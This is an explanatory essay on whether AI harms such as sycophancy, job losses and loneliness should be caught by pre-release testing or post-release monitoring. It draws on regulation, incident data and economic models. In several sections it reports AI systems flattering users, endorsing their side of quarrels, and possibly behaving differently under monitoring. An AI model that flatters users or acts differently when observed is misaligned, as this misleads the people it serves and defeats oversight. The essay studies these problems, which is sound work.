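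After release, signatories must keep gathering information on the model's capabilities, propensities or effects, to check whether the risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, incident forms, conversations with affected groups, privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs and support for independent research. Signatories must also generally give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and they can't normally delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days.

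The Code applies both pre-release tests and monitoring to the same risks, rather than dividing harms between them. The weakness is that monitoring is based on the risks a company has already identified, so a company that left sycophancy off its list has little reason under the Code to look for it later.

The Code remained voluntary in late 2026, but the law behind it is now in force. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the law.

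The Commission promised that for the first year, which ended on August 2, 2026, it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

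The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how companies should divide responsibility for risks among their staff. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This questioning is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a diffuse harm, because an incident has a date and a company that can explain it.

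### What developers actually report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide the best counts in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, using the seven base-system categories from Solaiman and colleagues. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report in each category: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did.

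Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Across the seven categories, Google's release reports averaged 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and Mistral's 0.32. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

The comparison probably favors outside evaluators. Their papers entered the sample because they evaluated something, while a developer's report scores zero for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not the quality of the evaluation. Still, a developer average below 1 means that the typical entry was a vague mention or nothing at all.

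Reporting has also declined in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers knew how to measure it. The overall trend is less steady, with the average for new models rising from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

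Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said companies focus most on offensive content because it can damage their reputation. The sample is small, but their answers fit the scores, in which sensitive content had the most consistent coverage.

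These figures don't show how often developers study job losses or emotional dependence, because Reuel and colleagues left out the society side of the scheme. But the seven categories should be easy to report on, since developers control them and can often assess them before anyone has built an application. If developers report so little even there, making them responsible for a level is not enough to ensure that they assess its harms. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, but they can't find out what a company paid its moderators unless the company discloses it.

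### Where a harm appears and where it is cheapest to catch

The level where a harm appears may be a bad place to test for it. Weidinger and colleagues say evaluators can find the same broad risk at all three layers, and even homogenization can appear both in a model's answers and across a population. If evaluators strictly tested each harm at its own level, they would therefore often be testing where it is most expensive.

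Consider sycophancy. Suppose that months of flattery from an assistant raise the share of its users who are lonely from 20% to 21%. The harm arises between the person and the assistant, so the obvious test is an experiment that compares people who use the assistant with people who don't. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / (0.21 − 0.20)² ≈ 25,600 people

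Researchers would have to follow more than 51,000 people for months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. Yet one percentage point of a billion users is 10 million people. Testing the model on 10,000 prompts costs far less, and if the model flatters too much, the developer can retrain it before anyone uses it.

A static test for flattery is useful only if flattery in the test correlates with harm to people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest establishing this link first, through experiments with people that show which patterns in a model's behaviour do damage. Researchers would then turn those patterns into static tests that evaluators can run on every new model. The experiments cost more than the static tests but would not be needed for every release. Someone would still have to repeat them as models and users change, because a link found with one model may not hold for the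 next.

Even a validated test can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. If a developer trains a model to avoid the phrases a test counts as flattery, the model may still flatter in other ways. Citing this law, Weidinger and colleagues want to keep the tests that provide assurance away from the people who train the models.

A harm is sometimes easier to detect at a higher level, because an effect too small to notice in any one conversation can become visible across a whole society. But evidence at that level can take a long time to arrive. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media's link to eating disorders in teenagers, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

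Testing a model can give some warning of job losses before they appear in employment figures. Solaiman and colleagues suggest comparing a model's work on a task with a person's. An evaluator can do that before release, but the result shows only which jobs are exposed.

Timing also affects what anyone can do about a harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite a principle from safety engineering that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. This is a reason to test early, even for harms that appear late. But they also cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects become easier to know as it develops, while the technology itself becomes harder to change. The dilemma is a little less severe for software, because a developer can update a model after release. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to test at several points in a system's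 life and keep monitoring its effects once people use it.

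## The view that most of the work belongs after release

Weidinger and colleagues would spread evaluation over a system's whole life, but other researchers want most of the effort to come after release. They argue that harm depends on the context in which people use a model, and that nobody can reproduce this in a laboratory. If so, evidence gathered during use is better than evidence gathered beforehand, and money and staff should go to collecting it.

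### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this with phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model that wrote the email has no access to that page. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email.

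They make a similar point about disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading social media posts contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could have an honest model summarise real news stories and then add the misleading slant himself.

Both examples need someone with bad intentions, which most diffuse harms don't. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives two cases without an attacker. Social media recommender systems succeeded at keeping people engaged, as the companies intended, but also amplified polarization. A hiring tool ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, because it had learned from biased hiring decisions. The hiring case is less convincing, since a tester could have caught the bias before release by submitting the same CV with a different college on it.

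Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures. They say it makes sense to study a flawed model when people rely on it too much for legal or medical advice. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

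That seems right, so the argument is much stronger for some diffuse harms than for others. Sycophancy is more like the bad medical advice than the phishing email, because a tester can often see the fault in the reply. The context argument fits job losses almost perfectly, because the replies may have no fault.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that people change their behaviour in response to an AI system and find uses for it that its developers never planned. A model may also behave differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another AI system. Stein and Dunlop (2024) say in *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that testing a model on high-school exam questions can't reveal much about harm to society.

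Some of the missing context is who else uses the model. Suppose a model has a slight bias against applicants with certain names. If only one company uses it to screen CVs, those applicants can apply elsewhere, but if most companies in an industry use it, they may be rejected everywhere. A laboratory test would give the same result in both situations.

Still, a lab can reproduce a good deal of what people type, so "nobody can reproduce the context" is too strong. Deployment simulation, described earlier, does this by testing a new model on real conversations. But people must already have had those conversations with an earlier model, so the method partly depends on evidence from use. It also can't show what those people would have done after reading the new model's reply, and a lab can reproduce very little of what happens to people afterward.

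### From better evidence to a shift in effort

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor adopt Marchant and Stevens's scheme of four approaches to governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before harm, while liability and resilience mostly deal with it afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the first two are "poorly suited" to AI, because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. Liability suits AI better, but courts may be unable to establish what caused the harm.

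They therefore put resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, at the centre of policy. Building it includes preparing in advance, for instance by setting up early warning systems or protecting the free press and fair labour markets. They also want policymakers to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would still test models before release, but for a different purpose. Their 2024 essay "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" argues that red-teaming should warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than test whether a model can be misused, since it always can be. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it can't prevent.

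Supporters of this view also think it is easier to catch misuse afterward than to build a model that prevents it. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while a model has to judge each request as it comes. This advantage only partly applies to diffuse harms. A long history would reveal a pattern of flattery better than a single reply, but there is no offending user whose account could be closed.

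Other industries provide some evidence that monitoring works. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tracks the effects of drugs across the population and can add warnings or withdraw a drug. They also note that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. But the FDA monitors drugs that have already passed clinical trials, so its record supports adding monitoring to AI testing much more than it supports moving effort from testing to monitoring.

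### Linking three kinds of data

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect three kinds of information and connect them:

- Model integration and usage: which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The companies that host models on their servers usually have this.
- Application usage: what people do with each application. Its developer usually has this.
- Incidents and impacts: what happens to people and society. Surveys, public statistics and incident reports are the main sources.

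Governments would then connect the results to a specific remedy, such as a change to a model's safeguards.

An invented example shows how the chain could work. Suppose a government wants to know whether sycophantic advice is leading people to see less of their families. The company hosting a model reports that 40 applications use it, including one that gives relationship advice to three million people. That application's developer provides conversations from users who agreed to share them. Graders find that the share of replies endorsing the user's side of a quarrel without question rose from 20% before a model update in March to 35% after it.

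Researchers survey the users in February and again in September. Contact with relatives has fallen, most of all among the heaviest users. The model may not be the cause, because people on bad terms with their families may seek more advice. The researchers therefore survey users of a similar application that kept the old model. If contact fell only where the model changed, the update is the likely cause. The developer can then restore the old version, and a third survey can check whether contact recovers.

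Each step depends on a different organisation handing something over. The February survey is the hardest part, because someone had to pay for it before there was any sign of a problem.

Stein and colleagues list the drawbacks of each kind of data. Data on usage by industry could reveal market opportunities to competitors. People who knowingly share their conversations may not be typical users. A company that has to publish how much misuse it finds has a reason to find less. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of a complete chain for AI.

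### What monitoring consists of now

Current practice is a long way from this. The US review by Rao and colleagues divides monitoring into six categories and reports problems in all of them:

| Category | What it measures | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missing baselines and too few reliable answers to check against |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
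| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they want or how use changes them |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Models that may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | No settled measures of benefit, and incident logs that miss widespread harm |

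Sycophancy and manipulation belong mostly under human factors, where Rao and colleagues found the widest range of problems. This category came up more among workshop participants than in the published research, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Participants asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy. One said it matters whether the users are children or doctors, which companies often don't know. Asking users directly is unreliable because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

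Monitoring in every category is expensive, can invade privacy, and has few trusted standards. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find, such as in a company's own usage records.

The review collects practitioners' complaints from spring 2025 and research published up to that June. It doesn't measure how well monitoring works, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

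In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. The 5% figure is rough, and the true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix quietly may never appear in the database.

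### Why incident reports miss diffuse harms

People can only report incidents they notice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a raw count is hard to interpret even for harms that are easy to notice. The count can rise because journalists are paying more attention, more people are using AI, or each use has become more dangerous. The main public databases also rely on news stories, so they contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow ones.

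Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. If exposure grows faster than harm, each use is becoming safer even though total harm is still rising.

Their main example is conversations where US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often a chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. To estimate exposure, they took the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who, according to OpenAI, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the result by an estimated rate of bad replies, which fell from about 60% before August 2025 to about 8% at the end of that year.

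| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

According to the estimates, the problem was never rare, and the total number of bad replies rose while the rate fell by almost half. The database entries instead suggest that a rare problem became six times as common. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests rather than cases of harm to a user.

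The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The rates of bad replies come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, so they may be too high for ordinary ones. A bad reply also may not injure anyone. Even so, the totals would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for the database to give a fair picture.

For harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, the paper recommends using data from AI providers and running prevalence surveys, which ask a sample of people whether something has happened to them. Labour statistics similarly track job losses.

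Two features of this example weaken the case for moving effort away from testing. The apparent improvement comes from OpenAI's measurements of how successive models reply to difficult conversations, and a developer can make such measurements before release. Also, one of the main reasons to monitor is to find harms that nobody predicted, but the method can't discover a new kind of harm, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because the analyst has to name the harm before estimating it.

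### The danger of finding out too late

The best-known objection to waiting for evidence is that a technology may be hard to change by the time its effects are clear. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with the motor car as one of his examples. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

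The other half of the dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, supports the case for monitoring. If the commission couldn't foresee what cars would do, more careful study before they went on sale might not have helped. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could still correct later, rather than trying to forecast better. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

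Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI very quickly, but in April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in "consequential tasks". Organisations need time to redesign their work around a new tool, and regulators can use that time. This argument is reasonable for job losses but much weaker for sycophancy, which can cause harm without any organisation redesigning its work. According to the figures Mengesha and colleagues use, ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.

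Their own comparison between transport and social media is a bigger problem for their view. When a self-driving car crashes, the cause is usually fairly clear and the company's reputation suffers immediately. With social media, they write, attribution is "extremely hard", the research is still contested and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Nearly all diffuse harms resemble those of social media, where years of evidence from use have not settled the argument about harm.

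### Who takes the risk and who holds the data

Monitoring can't begin until people are exposed to a model, so users become the test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that critics have often accused Tesla of treating its customers as beta testers. A defender of monitoring can reply that any release exposes people to faults the tests missed, and that without monitoring nobody learns from that exposure. A developer can also limit the damage by releasing a model to a small group first.

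For diffuse harms, however, a small group may not be enough to reveal the harm. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 21% would take more than 51,000 people, so a trial release to 10,000 would protect everyone else but probably miss the effect. Some of the people at risk also never chose to take part, such as the junior lawyer who doesn't get hired.

Companies hold most of the data. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers collect some information on the effects of their models but generally don't share it. One early exception they mention is Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no company that sees the conversations.

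Stein and colleagues reply that governments can require companies to share data. A British law from 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics make businesses answer its surveys, and the office receives aggregated data from payment companies. The EU's monitoring duties go some way toward this for AI. But payment totals are less intimate than conversations about a marriage or a fear, and Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. The records that would reveal most about sycophancy are the ones people have the best reasons to keep private, so monitoring will probably have to rely heavily on consent and surveys.

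### Acting on what monitoring finds

One of the US workshop participants asked who would act on the data, even if the data were good. Stein and colleagues try to answer this by defining monitoring to include a link to a remedy. They cite hospitals, where incident reporting works best when staff follow it with standard corrective steps.

A developer can take such steps for sycophancy, though with fewer options than before release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers have to correct a deployed model quickly, which rules out retraining from scratch. Resilience against job losses or a loss of public trust depends far more on governments. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They had yet to see concrete federal action even on widely supported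 measures such as transparency requirements and audits.

That essay is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it concludes that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking instead of restricting what companies release. That may be right for governments. But a developer that relaxes its tests now because it expects society to catch and repair the damage later is relying on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

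## The view that the cost of delay and error should decide

Medicine has institutions that look for damage after a product goes on sale, and its regulators have long had to decide how much evidence to demand beforehand. They treat this as a trade-off, because demanding more evidence makes patients wait longer for a useful product, while demanding less may let more patients use a harmful one. Some economists want governments to treat AI the same way, by estimating what each kind of mistake would cost.

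### When medical evidence can wait

The FDA's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) explains how the US regulator makes this choice for high-risk medical devices. Before approval, a manufacturer must give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, which roughly means that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Some other questions can be left until after approval.

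A short study of pacemaker leads, the wires that run to the heart, predicts their electrical performance well, but many mechanical failures appear only years after surgery. Since a lead may last ten years, a full study would keep a good one from patients for a decade. The FDA therefore accepts one or two years of data before approval, then has the manufacturer follow 1,000 patients for up to five years. It can do this because doctors have long used such leads and know the risks well. If the design is completely new, it asks for more evidence before approval.

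Regulators can also leave some evidence on rare injuries until after approval. In the 1980s, some contact lenses were approved for 30 days of continuous wear. A study then linked long wear to microbial keratitis, a severe infection of the cornea, and manufacturers cut the limit to seven days. In the late 1990s, they developed a material that let more oxygen through and again sought approval for 30 days. Keratitis is so rare that an ordinary trial couldn't show whether the new lenses were safer. The FDA proposed a large trial to check for milder corneal problems, then a study after approval covering about 5,000 patient-years of use.

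A developer could use the same approach for a diffuse harm. Before release, it could test whether a chatbot discourages users from calling their friends, and after release it could survey users about loneliness. The approach only works if the early sign predicts the later harm.

The FDA is stricter about evidence that its approval depends on. If a device's benefits outweigh its risks only because of a particular safeguard, the manufacturer has to show beforehand that the safeguard works. The FDA also allows a compromise for diagnostic tests that can detect both common and rare infections. The manufacturer may sell the test while its software hides the results for the rare ones, until there is enough evidence to justify showing them. Similarly, an AI company could release a chatbot with its long-term memory switched off until the company had studied how memory affects users.

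All of this depends on the FDA's power to make a study a condition of approval, and to withdraw approval if the manufacturer doesn't finish the study or the results are bad. The agency warns that relying on later data could put patients at risk if nobody collects the data in time. By the same reasoning, a regulator that can't force an AI company to study its users should demand more evidence before release.

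### What a clean result rules out

The contact lens case depends on how little a small study can show about a rare event. Under the statistical rule of three, if a harm occurs in none of n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each user has a chance r of being harmed, the chance that all n users escape harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

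(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

When r is small, (1 − r)ⁿ is close to e^(−rn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn must be about 3, so r is about 3/n.

The table applies the rule to a model with a billion users.

| People in the trial, none harmed | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible victims among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 |

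The last row matches the earlier example in which flattery led one user in 500,000 to a grave injury. To rule out that rate, a developer would have to follow 1.5 million people and find no such injury, and a trial that large is close to a public release.

The rule also applies to replies. A developer that replays 100,000 conversations and finds no bad reply can estimate that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, and can cheaply replay more to lower that limit. This is one reason to look for rare bad replies before release and rare injuries afterward.

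The rule of three, however, assumes that the people in the trial resemble the eventual users, so a trial of adults can't show how common the harm might be among teenagers. It also assumes that someone would recognise the harm. If a fifth of people are lonely anyway, a trial will find lonely users whether or not the AI made them lonely, so the researchers need a comparison group. Many diffuse harms are small increases in a common problem like this, and the rule doesn't work for them.

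### The case for proof before sale

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues that developers of the most capable AI models should have to convince a regulator that a model is safe enough before selling it. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares these models to Class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk group. The regulator would start with lighter approval requirements and strong transparency requirements, then set firmer standards as it learned more.

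The institute argues that the FDA gained many of its powers after disasters. In 1937, a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and a law passed the next year gave the agency the power to review drugs before sale. In the 1960s, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The institute wants governments to act on AI before a similar disaster.

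It also argues that an approval gate changes what companies disclose. A company that can't sell its product without approval has a strong reason to give the regulator good evidence. Without a gate, outsiders have to find evidence of harm themselves.

The burden of proof is especially important for diffuse harms because the evidence is so often unclear. If outsiders have to prove that a chatbot makes people lonelier, they will probably fail and it will stay on the market, but if the developer has to prove that it doesn't, the developer will probably fail too and it will never be released. Who has to prove the point could therefore determine the outcome before anyone collects data.

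The main difficulty with the proposal is that no developer could show in advance that a model won't narrow public opinion over ten years, so a strict rule would block every model, including the good ones. The commentary *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* questions the demand that a model be "proven safe" and adds that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

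The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges much of the problem. The FDA mostly deals with risks to life from using a product, and is weaker on risks that come from wider social conditions. For example, some medical software underestimated how much care Black patients needed because it relied on past healthcare spending. The institute says that such problems may not show up in clinical trials or in the monitoring of a single device. It therefore expects AI to need more monitoring after release as well as approval before it. It also warns that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies.

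The institute says an approval gate works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. Excessive flattery in single replies probably meets this condition, but job losses don't, because nobody knows which jobs will be lost until employers start using the model. For harms that depend on context, the institute would rely on regulators of particular industries, with a second approval gate for high-risk uses. The AI Now Institute (2024) likewise finds that the FDA's approach fits applications best, and that it may be impossible to identify every harm from a general model in advance.

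### Why lawsuits don't fill the gap

A government could skip approval and let victims sue. If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a good reason to test their models without being told to. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better:

- Knowledge: lawsuits work better if companies understand the risks better than the government does.
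- Ability to pay: they work worse if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- Chance of a lawsuit: they work worse if the company may never face one.
- Administrative costs: legal disputes are expensive, but so is supervising companies that never hurt anyone.

Diffuse harms do badly on the third point. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) notes that victims may not sue if a harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. His model shows how much this matters. A company spends x on care, which gives it a chance p(x) of causing harm worth h. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

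x + p(x) × h

A company that faces a lawsuit only with probability q, and can't pay more than its assets y, minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose an assistant's bad advice costs a billion people $10 each, so the total harm, h, is $10 billion. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $10. Some victims might sue together, but they would still have to show that the assistant caused their losses. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is 1%, even a company that could pay the full $10 billion would take only as much care as if the harm were $100 million.

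Courts could in theory correct this by multiplying the damages by 1/q, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Here the penalty would be $1 trillion, which no company could pay. The remedy also requires at least one successful lawsuit, and a court holds a company responsible only for harm the company caused.

In Shavell's model, using both regulation and lawsuits is best in most cases. The safety rule can then be less strict, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier companies to do more than the rule requires. But if q or y is low enough, lawsuits add nothing and regulation alone is best. This seems to be true of many diffuse harms. The regulator still knows less than the company, so in the model it has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

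### Choices that nobody can reverse

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a reason to be careful with permanent decisions, using the example of land that someone might develop. If people may later learn how valuable the untouched land is, leaving it alone has an extra value, because they can still develop it later but can't restore it once it has been developed.

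Here is an invented example. A dam would be worth 60. The valley it would flood is worth either 20 or 90, with equal probability, so 55 on average. A planner who compares the averages builds the dam. But suppose that a year's delay costs 5 and reveals the valley's true value. The planner then builds if the value is 20 and keeps the valley if it is 90:

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 − 5 = 70

Waiting is better by 10, even though the dam looked like the better choice at first.

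The OECD calls the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value", and says that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The last condition is the difficult one for AI. A year of laboratory tests may reveal that a model flatters people, but it probably won't reveal how the model affects employment, because nobody has used it yet. Delaying release to learn about employment would therefore have drawbacks and yield very little information.

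Two economic studies of AI reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. According to the summary in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the risk of disaster over time, whether or not they use the technology, which favours delaying its deployment. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's social costs by using it, which can favour faster adoption as long as they can reverse it.

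Both assumptions are plausible, for different harms. The worst combination is an effect that appears only in use and is hard to undo, because the use that reveals the effect also does the damage. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study a similar problem in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. They examine when a regulator should promise not to reconsider a decision, given that undoing it is costly and new information comes only from going ahead.

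### Approval, withdrawal and limited release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models testing before release and learning after it together. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. Before release, the company pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers everyone's confidence that the product is good. The company gives up if confidence falls far enough, and the product goes on sale if confidence rises far enough. Evidence continues to arrive after release, perhaps at a different rate, and the product should be withdrawn if confidence falls below a separate threshold.

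Without regulation, the company in this model would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same amount either way. The government can make the company pay for harm, order withdrawals, require approval, or combine these measures. The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If there is no such benefit, making the company pay for all the harm is enough. If the benefit is large, the threat of lawsuits can discourage the company from developing the product. The government should then drop liability and set fairly lenient standards for approval and withdrawal.

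The working-paper version, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), compares this result with existing industries. Ordinary products face little regulation before or after sale but many lawsuits. Aircraft makers face lenient certification and serious liability, while drug makers face clinical trials but few lawsuits. Approval takes an average of twelve years for drugs and three to seven for medical devices, while tests of the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two.

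AI could resemble drugs in this respect if good models bring large benefits that their developers can't charge for. But lenient testing before release is a good idea only if evidence of harm emerges afterward and someone acts on it. If monitoring can barely detect a product's harm, confidence in it may never fall far enough for it to be withdrawn, however bad the product is.

Guerreiro and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI and recommend a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it requires the developer to try the model on a limited number of people, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They compare this with a tax on the harm a model turns out to cause, which works much like liability. The tax fails if developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they underestimate what they will have to pay.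 The regulator could correct for this if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would have reason to misreport their beliefs to lower their taxes.

The model also covers harms that users don't take into account, which seems relevant to sycophancy. Normally, people pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, which gives the company some reason to fix it. Users who enjoy flattery and don't notice its effects will pay full price. The company then has even less reason to hold back the AI system than if the harm fell on strangers, because in the model the company may suffer some of the harm that spreads through society.

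How well a limited release works depends on its size. In the model, the chance of learning about the harm is (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number needed to learn for certain, and α is a number below 1 that sets how quickly small trials become informative. Suppose α is 0.5 and the trial has 10,000 people. If certainty takes 100,000 people, the chance of learning is about 32%. If it takes a billion, as it might for an effect on public opinion, the chance is about 0.3%.

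In a limited release, the developer can choose at random who gets access, which creates a comparison group. This is a big advantage that the model leaves out. After a full release, people who don't use the AI are likely to differ from those who do, so researchers will struggle to tell what caused any difference in their lives.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release. In April 2026, the company gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider release. This shows that a company will sometimes accept such a limit, although the main worry there was hacking, which is much easier to recognise than a gradual change in what people believe. They also conclude that the case for acting before release is stronger when harms are hard to measure and attribute. This is true if the alternative is a tax or a lawsuit, but their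 own policy relies on the limited release to reveal the harm, so it has part of the same problem.

### When a test pays for itself

A simple formula brings these considerations together. A pre-release test is worth running if:

p × d × (h × T + L) > C

Here p is the chance that a model has a particular defect, and d is the chance that the test catches it. If the defect gets through, it does harm h per month for T months, until monitoring leads to a fix, and L is the harm that remains after the fix. C is the cost of testing, delay and false alarms. The left side is the average harm that the test prevents beyond what monitoring alone would prevent.

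The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real model. Let p = 0.1, d = 0.6, h = 10, T = 3, L = 20 and C = 2, with all harms and costs in the same unit. Then:

0.1 × 0.6 × (10 × 3 + 20) = 3

The test prevents 3 units of harm and costs 2, so it pays. Now suppose that the test catches only one defect in twenty, so d = 0.05:

0.1 × 0.05 × (10 × 3 + 20) = 0.25

This test costs eight times as much as the harm it prevents. If the other numbers stay the same, a test has to catch more than 40% of defects to be worth running.

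Better monitoring can also make a good test unnecessary. If monitoring leads to a fix in one month instead of three, the first test prevents only 1.8 units of harm and is no longer worth running. But if the harm that remains after the fix is 40 instead of 20, the test again prevents 3 units. The formula thus reflects Arrow and Fisher's concern about permanent damage, since quick monitoring can't replace a test if most of the harm will remain anyway.

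False alarms can easily be the largest part of C. In the example, 90% of models don't have the defect. If the test wrongly holds up one in ten of those, and each unnecessary delay costs 20, the false alarms cost:

0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8

That leaves only 0.2 for everything else. A developer that wants to make testing worthwhile might therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by making the test cheaper to run.

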